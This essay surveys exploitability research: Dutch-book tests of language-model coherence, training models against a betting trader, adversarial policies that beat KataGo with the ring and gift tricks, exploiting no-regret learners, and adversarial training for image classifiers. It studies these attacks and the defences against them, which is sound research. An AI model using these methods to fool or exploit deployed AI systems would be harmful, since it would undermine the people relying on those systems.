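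One such agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it has in its account. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the reward goes into that hypothesis's account. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and can no longer win. To keep giving every hypothesis new chances, the agent also pays out small allowances, for example 1/(n·i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount in the long run, but the total paid out grows very slowly. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round. This guarantee limits overestimation after any given number of rounds, while the criterion for logical inductors guarantees nothing by a specific time, but it covers only the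 first condition.

The agent again needs more computing time than its adversaries. If a hypothesis could run the agent's program, it could always recommend an option the agent was about to reject and promise slightly more than the agent's estimate. The agent could never test the hypothesis, because that would require taking an option it rejects. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent that stays within a time limit can cover every hypothesis that runs within the same limit. Their auction exceeds the limit by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

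When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, each tries to maximize only its current reward. In the long run, each earns on average at least as much as it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. For almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of agents that meet the two conditions will converge to it or to something arbitrarily close. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in this game, unlike agents that minimize regret, but the two conditions don't guarantee that they will.

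## Betting against the probabilities of language models

A logical inductor is too slow to run, but a tester can bet against a language model. The model will output a probability for almost any event, and a computer can treat those probabilities as prices and search for the most profitable bets against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this to fifteen models and used the profit to measure how incoherent each one was.

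Andrews and Sarkar's trader sees only the model's answers. It wins only if it finds a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the events. They could score forecasts of stock returns ten years away as soon as the model made them.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to n events, and the tester knows how the events are logically related. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader buys bᵢ tickets on event i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. Its guaranteed profit is whatever it makes in its worst outcome, and the measure is the largest such profit:

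max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The cap on total stakes prevents a trader with any sure profit from multiplying it without limit. The problem is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly if the list of outcomes isn't too long.

By the minimax theorem, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the smallest t such that changing each stated probability by at most t could make the list coherent. A guaranteed profit of 0.01 per dollar therefore means that at least one probability must change by at least one percentage point for coherence.

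In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps a third of the gap, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

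### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. Each question showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in some range. Cutoffs at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divide the possible returns into four bins, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each question normally went to a fresh session with no memory of the others, as if a different user had asked it. Across all variations of this design, the models gave 365,100 answers.

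The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. The trader made an average of 0.2 cents per dollar against it, about forty times what rounding could explain. The trader made 19.9 cents per dollar against Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models in the sample, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on these questions.

Accuracy varied far less, with the models' Brier scores ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training.

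Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in the trader's profit, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy, as measured by Brier score. The correlation between profit and accuracy holds for these fifteen models but doesn't follow from the definition, since a model that held coherent probabilities dogmatically could be inaccurate and still lose nothing to the trader.

Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much easier to exploit. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, for example that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly raised the profit from betting against the model, and the worst raised it about tenfold. In the two most damaging notes, the asker either expressed optimism or admitted knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even if optimism is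 evidence about the stock, it should move the probabilities of an event and its complement in opposite directions. A model that drifts towards 70% on every question will instead give the two probabilities a total above 1.

Relevant information also sometimes hurt. Telling the model how many past returns fell in each bin lowered the profit, but telling it to count them itself raised it a lot, as did adding a news headline about the company.

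The profit also depends on which questions the tester asks, and adding a question can never lower it. To control for the number of questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length. The trader made more profit on lists whose events had more logical connections. A model may therefore look coherent only because it was tested on a short list of loosely related events.

### Separate conversations

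When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and films. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could usually construct Dutch books in more than half of their scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for its smaller Gemma 4. They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across all their conversations.

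A husband and wife who share a bank account can disagree about rain without either being irrational, but they are not a very good comparison for separate sessions of a language model. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, GPT-OSS-120B gave the identical answer all five times in 95% of cases. The same model therefore reliably puts incompatible prices on related claims, rather than forming different opinions in different sessions. A company that let it set prices for many customers would pay out on all of those prices from one account.

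Coherence within a conversation is also a weak standard, because probabilities can add up correctly and still ignore the evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models follow the evidence by inventing classes of protein, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities after each experiment. By the end, models that answered without step-by-step reasoning gave the right class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than exact Bayesian updating did. With step-by-step reasoning, the best of them matched exact updating on the simpler problems.

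### Ten checks and a patched forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a narrower method, with ten checks that each cover two to four related questions. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, two paraphrases must get the same probability, and P(A) times P(B given A) must equal P(A and B).

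Their trader deals with a market maker who changes the price as the trader buys. A trader who moves a claim's price from p to p′ gains ln p′ − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. The model therefore loses more from an error of a given size when its probabilities are near 0 or 1. A model that gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation loses about 0.01, while one that gives them 0.89 and 0.01 loses about 0.06. Both losses would be 0.05 under Andrews and Sarkar's measure.

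Paleka and colleagues compared these losses with Brier scores on questions whose answers were already known, some from forecasting websites and some generated from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that failed it more tended to be slightly more accurate. All ten checks together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, only somewhat higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Much of the link between coherence and accuracy may exist simply because stronger models do better at both.

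If incoherent forecasts tend to be less accurate, removing the incoherence might improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that takes a question, generates related ones, and asks a base model about all of them. It then calculates the consistent probabilities that the best trader would move the prices to, and returns the one for the original question. They applied this correction to GPT-4o mini up to four times in a row. The table shows the results on news questions after the fourth round. Lower numbers are better throughout.

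| Corrected check | Loss on that check | Average loss on all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The expected evidence check requires P(A) to equal the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B. Each correction improved results on the check it targeted, but its effects elsewhere were erratic. Correcting negation doubled the loss on conditional probabilities and made the forecasts less accurate.

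### Why a more coherent forecast can be less accurate

This seems to contradict the theorem that supports Joyce's accuracy argument: the coherent list c\* nearest to an incoherent list c is closer to the truth in every outcome w. More exactly,

|c\* − w|² ≤ |c − w|² − |c − c\*|².

So moving to c\* reduces the total squared error whatever happens, by at least the square of the distance moved. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that the same holds for any continuous scoring rule under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her real probabilities, though what counts as "nearest" depends on the rule. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no condition weaker than that is sufficient.

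Suppose a forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and rain of any kind a probability of 0.55. Predd and colleagues use these numbers for two events where the first implies the second. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both.

| Outcome | Total error | Error on "heavy rain" | Error on "any rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 → 0.125 | 0.0025 → 0.0625 | 0.2025 → 0.0625 |
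| Light rain | 1.105 → 0.625 | 0.9025 → 0.5625 | 0.2025 → 0.0625 |
| Dry | 1.205 → 1.125 | 0.9025 → 0.5625 | 0.3025 → 0.5625 |

The total always falls by at least 0.08. But the forecast of heavy rain gets worse if it rains heavily, and the forecast of any rain gets worse if it stays dry.

The theorem covers only the total score for each set of questions, whereas Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question. If the model answers the related questions less accurately, the correction can make the original answer worse while improving the total. This would explain the negation result if GPT-4o mini is worse at negated questions. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it. The correction also uses the logarithmic score, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the Brier score.

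The corrected answers also don't come from one coherent list, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The corrected forecaster averages the first two and answers about 0.55, but when asked the paraphrase, it averages the last two and answers about 0.65. To get the theorem's benefit, it would have to correct all the answers together and use the same corrected list for every question.

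Even then, the benefit can be tiny. In Andrews and Sarkar's example with three ranges of returns, the nearest coherent answers each differ from the original ones by about 0.011, so the theorem guarantees a reduction in total squared error of only 0.0004. Small inconsistencies add very little to squared error, which helps explain how models can differ so much in profit and so little in Brier score.

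### Traders limited to a few claims

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this kind of measurement to define understanding. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. The limit on the number of claims restricts the class of traders, as polynomial running time does in logical induction.

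A trader limited to two claims can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two phrasings. A trader who can use three claims can also exploit failures of simple inferences. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C", and 0.5 to "A is higher than C". Any two of these probabilities are compatible, so a trader limited to two claims can't profit. But the first two claims imply the third, which therefore needs a probability of at least 0.8. A trader who sells a third of a ticket on each of the first two claims and buys a third of a ticket on the last makes at least 10 cents.

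Each class of traders contains the one before it, so the guaranteed profit never falls as k grows. Once k reaches the total number of claims, the standard is full coherence. For a fixed k, a computer can check every permitted bet in polynomial time, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy infers that a reasoner with limited time can understand only by degrees.

"Understanding" overstates what this definition captures. Dragonevskiy concedes that a coherent flat-earther would satisfy it, and that it covers only how claims bear on each other, not how words relate to the world. The definition is more useful for locating weaknesses. A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family lost almost nothing on claims about capital cities, but its median loss was above 0.4 on comparisons of mountains and rivers.

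### What prediction training leaves out

Dragonevskiy also argues that a model trained to predict text might answer differently when a question's wording changes. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, while those who deny it write formally 30% of the time. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one, because the style is evidence about who is writing. A trader can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 70 cents in the formal context, buy one from it for 30 cents in the informal context, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More training data wouldn't remove this gap, since the predictor is already perfect.

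The predictor is right to take account of style when predicting text, but a user's wording is usually no evidence about the height of a mountain. Ordinary prediction training never compares the answers to two wordings of the same question.

Dragonevskiy concludes that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap, which seems too strong. If training rewards a model for being right about events rather than for imitating authors, and wording has no bearing on the events, the best answer is the same for both wordings. Some evidence suggests that this works. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that when Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, it became harder to exploit on Paleka and colleagues' checks, though the training didn't target consistency.

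Andrews also proposes using the linear program as a training penalty, which would need no human labels. He recommends it only alongside other training signals, because a model could avoid the penalty and still have terrible beliefs.

### Training against the trader

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy decided to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in every model tested. The highest median among the four models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, was 0.024, so by that rule there was nothing worth fixing.

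Dragonevskiy accepted the verdict for that measure but examined the results in more detail. A model that confidently answers yes to everything passes the checks on paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparison and fails only on negation, so pooling the checks had hidden the failures. Trading between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, the trader made an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. Because this analysis came after the fact, Dragonevskiy wrote down new criteria for the training experiments before each run, in the project's own files rather than an outside registry.

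The first training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A control version was trained only to answer factual questions. The other version's training also included a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to two claims. A later experiment added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known, and a third repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each arrow in the table runs from the control to the version trained against the trader.

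| Training | Profit from negation | Profit from two formats | Accuracy on new facts | Failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader only, 1.5 billion | 0.331 → 0.003 | 0.094 → 0.043 | 86% → 79% | Formats, accuracy |
| With accuracy term, 1.5 billion | 0.282 → 0.0015 | 0.116 → 0.041 | 83% → 85% | None |
| With accuracy term, 7 billion | 0.118 → 0.000 | 0.059 → 0.030 | One run of four fell to 51% | Formats, accuracy, stability |

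With the trader alone, two of the four runs collapsed. They became hard to exploit but did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, which satisfies every negation and paraphrase check but gives the user no information. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer had much relation to the truth. The other two runs kept most of their accuracy, so the penalty doesn't force a collapse, but it doesn't favour the informative solution either.

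Adding the accuracy term largely fixed this in the small model. Eight of ten runs stayed informative, exactly the number the criterion required. The accuracy term may not be the only cause, because this experiment also reduced the weight on the trader's profit and kept the best version of each model from several points in training. Four more runs with the accuracy term and the original profit weight also did well, but they too kept only the best version of each model.

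The trader was also necessary. With the accuracy term alone, profit from negation fell from 0.282 to 0.118, but profit from the two formats was no lower than in the control. Moving the original model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, without training, was not enough either. It raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61% but lowered it on paraphrases from 50% to 47%.

Training against traders limited to two claims improved coherence on chains of comparison, a pattern that needs three. This result went against Dragonevskiy's prediction and the ladder of trader classes. The loss on these chains, already small, fell in all ten runs, to less than half that of the untrained model on average. The trained coherence seems to depend more on the words involved than on the number of claims.

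At 7 billion parameters, the reduction in profit between formats was 1.9-fold, just short of the required twofold. One run collapsed and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Four exploratory runs with less weight on the trader or more on accuracy all avoided collapse, which suggests that these weights need adjusting for each model size. The low profits at this size are also hard to interpret, because the model was almost completely confident in most of its answers even before training.

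All these experiments relied on knowing the logical relations between claims, which are not given in ordinary text. Dragonevskiy therefore also trained a small network to act as the trader. It chose among eight possible bets, four based on true relations and four on false ones, without labels showing which were which. By the end of training, it placed 75% of its stakes on the bets based on true relations, up from about half, and a model trained against it was about as hard to exploit as one trained against the exact trader. The claims still came from fixed templates, and nobody has yet shown that such a trader can find its bets in free text.

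## Strong game-playing programs that can still be beaten

Andrews and Sarkar's language models differed far more in exploitability than in accuracy. The comparison is cleaner in games, where exploitability has an exact meaning and anyone can measure a program's strength by letting it play.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player can guarantee winning at least a certain amount on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that amount, which is called the game's value. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value an opponent wins on average by playing the best response to it. For example, the guard who always watches the vault can lose 1 a night in a game whose value is 3/4, so his exploitability is 1/4.

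In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, the value of the game is zero, and a player who picks each move a third of the time can't be exploited. A player who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each loses an average of 10 cents a round to an opponent who always plays paper. But the uniform player wins nothing on average from someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win $1 a round from that opponent, even though it has an exploitability of $1, the highest possible. Always playing paper can therefore finish first in a tournament full of players who favor rock, while the uniform player breaks even on average.

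### Poker and the player who always folds

In small games, a computer can measure a strategy's exploitability by finding the best response to it. This is infeasible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players may bet any number of chips and the game has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The best programs of 2016 made the game smaller by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes. They then approximated an equilibrium of the smaller game, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

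Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested poker programs against a simple adversary called local best response. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each hand, and updates by Bayes' rule. It then picks the bet with the highest expected gain, assuming nobody will bet again. An opponent at a real table couldn't look up these probabilities. But local best response makes only legal moves, so it can't win more than a true best response would, and its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

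Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750, because they alternate between forced bets of 1,000 and 500. In the one-on-one matches of the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three programs finished less than 24 apart. Local best response won about 4,000 from Slumbot, which came second, and about 3,300 from Act1, which came third. Even when it could only call or fold, it won 522 from Slumbot and 407 from Act1.

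Nothing in the match results suggested losses this large. Slumbot also placed above Act1 in the matches, although the adversary won less from Act1. A program can improve a great deal in ordinary matches without becoming hard to exploit. A strategy can also be fairly hard to exploit and still play very badly. For example, a player who always folds is much less exploitable than both programs but loses to almost anyone.

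If local best response fails to beat a program, that is only weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to the same sizes, it lost 536 to this program, although a full best response with those sizes would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, local best response won about 2,400.

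### A bad Go player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search examines possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and with a few thousand per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Idealized versions of self-play converge to an unexploitable strategy, which gave some reason to hope that KataGo had come close to one.

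Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker couldn't read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did this during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random play, so it practised on early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

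The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go, then to end the game by passing too. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early, which completely stopped the trick, and repeated the attack.

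This time the attacker learned to beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

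The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the ring trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

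Enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. KataGo's wins in those years were good evidence that it beats people who are trying to play good Go. But the ring trick is bad Go against anyone else, so those wins were weak evidence of how KataGo would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

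### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and tried two defences of their own.

In one defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and this might explain why it misjudged large rings of stones. They therefore trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

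The defences worked well against old attackers but much less well against new ones. The original attacker never beat the KataGo network of December 2023, and each version of KataGo in the arms race learned to beat nearly all the attackers before it.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift trick | 512 | 91% |
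| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from outside the race | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

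In the gift trick, which was new, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. Most of the other attacks varied the size of the ring or the group of stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, even though it had never played against it before.

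Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But an attacker can keep training after the defence is in place, often with little computing. The attacker from outside the arms race used less than 5% of the compute that went into the network it beat. More search helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The defences therefore increased the resources an attack needs, which helps if the relevant attackers have small budgets, but none came close to ending the attacks.

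### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has become stronger since then. Its training site describes the transformer networks released in July 2026 as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and self-play moved to transformers from late August. KataGo's ratings are based on more than two million games, all between its own networks, so they include no opponent like the ring attacker. No published study appears to have trained a new attacker against these networks. The transformer that Tseng's team built also had the weakness, so the new architecture alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone.

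The world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after losing the first game (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). The terms favoured Shin. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, protected his lead, and won that game by four and a half points.

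This was ordinary good Go, and even the best human needed a head start to win that way. Pelrine had used the ring trick to beat an older KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap. We can learn from a match like Shin's how strong KataGo is, but almost nothing about what a trained attacker could do.

### A seller and a buyer who learns

All the Go attackers trained against frozen opponents. A player who learns after every round ought to be harder to exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in a zero-sum game, the opponent of a low-regret learner can't average more than the value of the game in the long run. Low regret is much weaker protection when both sides can gain, as they can in most dealings between buyers and sellers.

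*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In the paper's example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random. It is 25 cents in half of all rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 50 cents. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 25 cents a round.

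The buyer uses an algorithm that nearly always picks the option with the highest total reward so far, keeping a separate total for each value the item might have. Braverman and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based. Many standard low-regret algorithms are mean-based, including the one that shrinks each option's weight exponentially with its losses. Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first 600 of 1,200 rounds and charges $1 for the rest.

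- When the item is worth $1, the buyer never loses by buying and keeps doing so.
- When it is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents in each free round and loses 50 cents in each paid one. The total stays positive until the very end, so the buyer keeps buying.
- When it is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents in each free round and loses 75 cents in each paid one. The total reaches zero after 200 paid rounds, and the buyer stops.

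The seller therefore earns $200 in the first 200 paid rounds. In the other 400, the buyer buys half the time, which brings in another $200. The total of $400 is more than the $300 the best fixed price would earn. By offering more options, each of which turns from a bargain into a bad deal at a carefully chosen time, the seller can take almost all of the $600 the items are worth to the buyer.

The buyer who pays $1 for something worth 50 cents looks foolish but has no regret, because always buying and never buying would both have earned zero at that value. Braverman and colleagues also point out that the buyer, unlike us, doesn't know how the example is built, and so might reasonably take the high prices for a passing anomaly. A buyer who refuses to bid more than the item is worth does better, but the seller can still make $350.

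They also give a buyer's algorithm that resists exploitation. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did when the item was worth 25 cents, which was to stop after 200 paid rounds. An algorithm can keep its regret low against this kind of copying as well as against fixed bids, and the seller then can't do better in the long run than to charge the best fixed price.

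### Swap regret

Swap regret extends the idea to other games. Ordinary regret compares a learner with one action played in every round. Swap regret takes the rounds in which the learner played each action b, and asks how much better some other action would have done in exactly those rounds:

swap regret = Σ_b max_b′ Σ_(rounds where the learner played b) [payoff of b′ − payoff of b].

Deng and colleagues use a game like the following to show the difference. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell.

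| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn if it had to commit to a mixture of Top and Bottom, and the learner knew the mixture and gave its best reply. In this game it is zero. It replaces the value of a zero-sum game as the benchmark, so the opponent exploits the learner if it averages more than the Stackelberg value.

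The opponent plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000. A learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far plays Left during the first phase, which brings Left's total to 100. Bottom reduces that total to zero over the next 100 rounds. The learner then switches to Right, whose total is zero, and plays it for the last 900 rounds because Middle's total, which had fallen to −1,000, is still below zero. The opponent gains 2 in each of those rounds, or 1,800 in all.

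The learner ends with a payoff of zero. Always playing Left would have given −900, and always playing Middle or Right would have given zero, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But in the 900 rounds when it played Right, playing Middle instead would have earned 1 each time. Switching actions would not have helped in the rounds when it played Left. Its swap regret is therefore 900, or 0.45 per round.

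A learner with low swap regret escapes exploitation because each of its actions must be nearly a best reply to what the opponent did while the learner was playing that action. In the rounds when the learner plays Right, for example, the opponent's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom, and Right must be close to the best reply to that mixture. The opponent could have committed to the same mixture in advance, so it averages hardly more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same holds for every other action. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved that low swap regret is also necessary in simple repeated games: for every algorithm that lacks this property, there is some game in which an opponent can exploit the algorithm.

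Such algorithms are not hard to build. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a method that runs one ordinary low-regret algorithm for each action and combines their outputs. With only two actions, ordinary low regret already implies low swap regret, so the example above needs three.

The protection can be slow to take effect, because an opponent can still gain a lot when the learner's swap regret is small. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 whenever the learner picks Left, but the learner earns slightly more, say 0.01 more, by picking Right. The Stackelberg value is zero. A learner who picks Left half the time has a swap regret of 0.005 per round, but the opponent earns 0.5 per round. Games with private information, or with several moves per round, require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

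A learner that resists exploitation may still not play well. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes that an opponent's best long-run reply to a learner with low swap regret is to play the same strategy every round, the one it would choose if it had to commit in advance. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that when two such learners play each other, in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one of them would earn more by giving up learning and committing to a strategy.

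However, that opponent has to know the learner's payoffs, and the learner can mislead it about them. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) constructs a learner that keeps its swap regret low while acting as if it had completely different payoffs. The learner punishes the opponent for playing the best commitment until the opponent stops playing it, even if the opponent had correct advice from the start.

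## Adversarial training and the choice of allowed attacks

Researchers built defences into Go programs that stopped old attackers but not new ones, partly because a Go attacker can choose among many sequences of moves. With image classifiers, researchers can state exactly what an attacker may do. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a carefully chosen change to a photo, too small for people to see, can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training means training the network on these altered photos, called adversarial examples, and computing new ones against the network as it learns.

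Let θ be the network's parameters, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that is high when the network gets the image wrong. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker into this objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

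Here δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images. If this quantity is close to zero, hardly any image has an allowed change that fools the network. The attacker knows the network's parameters and chooses δ after they are fixed, so the network cannot adjust in response.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories. Each photo consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255. Even if the attacker makes only whole-number changes, this limit allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of a photo, too many to check.

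### Searching for the worst change

Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst change with a method called projected gradient descent. For each training photo, it works as follows:

1. Shift every number by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the photo, which shows for each number whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
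4. If a number is now more than 8 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered photo, using the original label.

Suppose one number starts at 100 and the random shift takes it to 103. If the loss keeps rising as this number increases, the number goes to 105, 107 and then 108, where it stays.

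Step 6 relies on Danskin's theorem, which says that if the search has found the worst change, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss under that change also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for these networks, but the loss on altered photos still fell steadily in the experiments.

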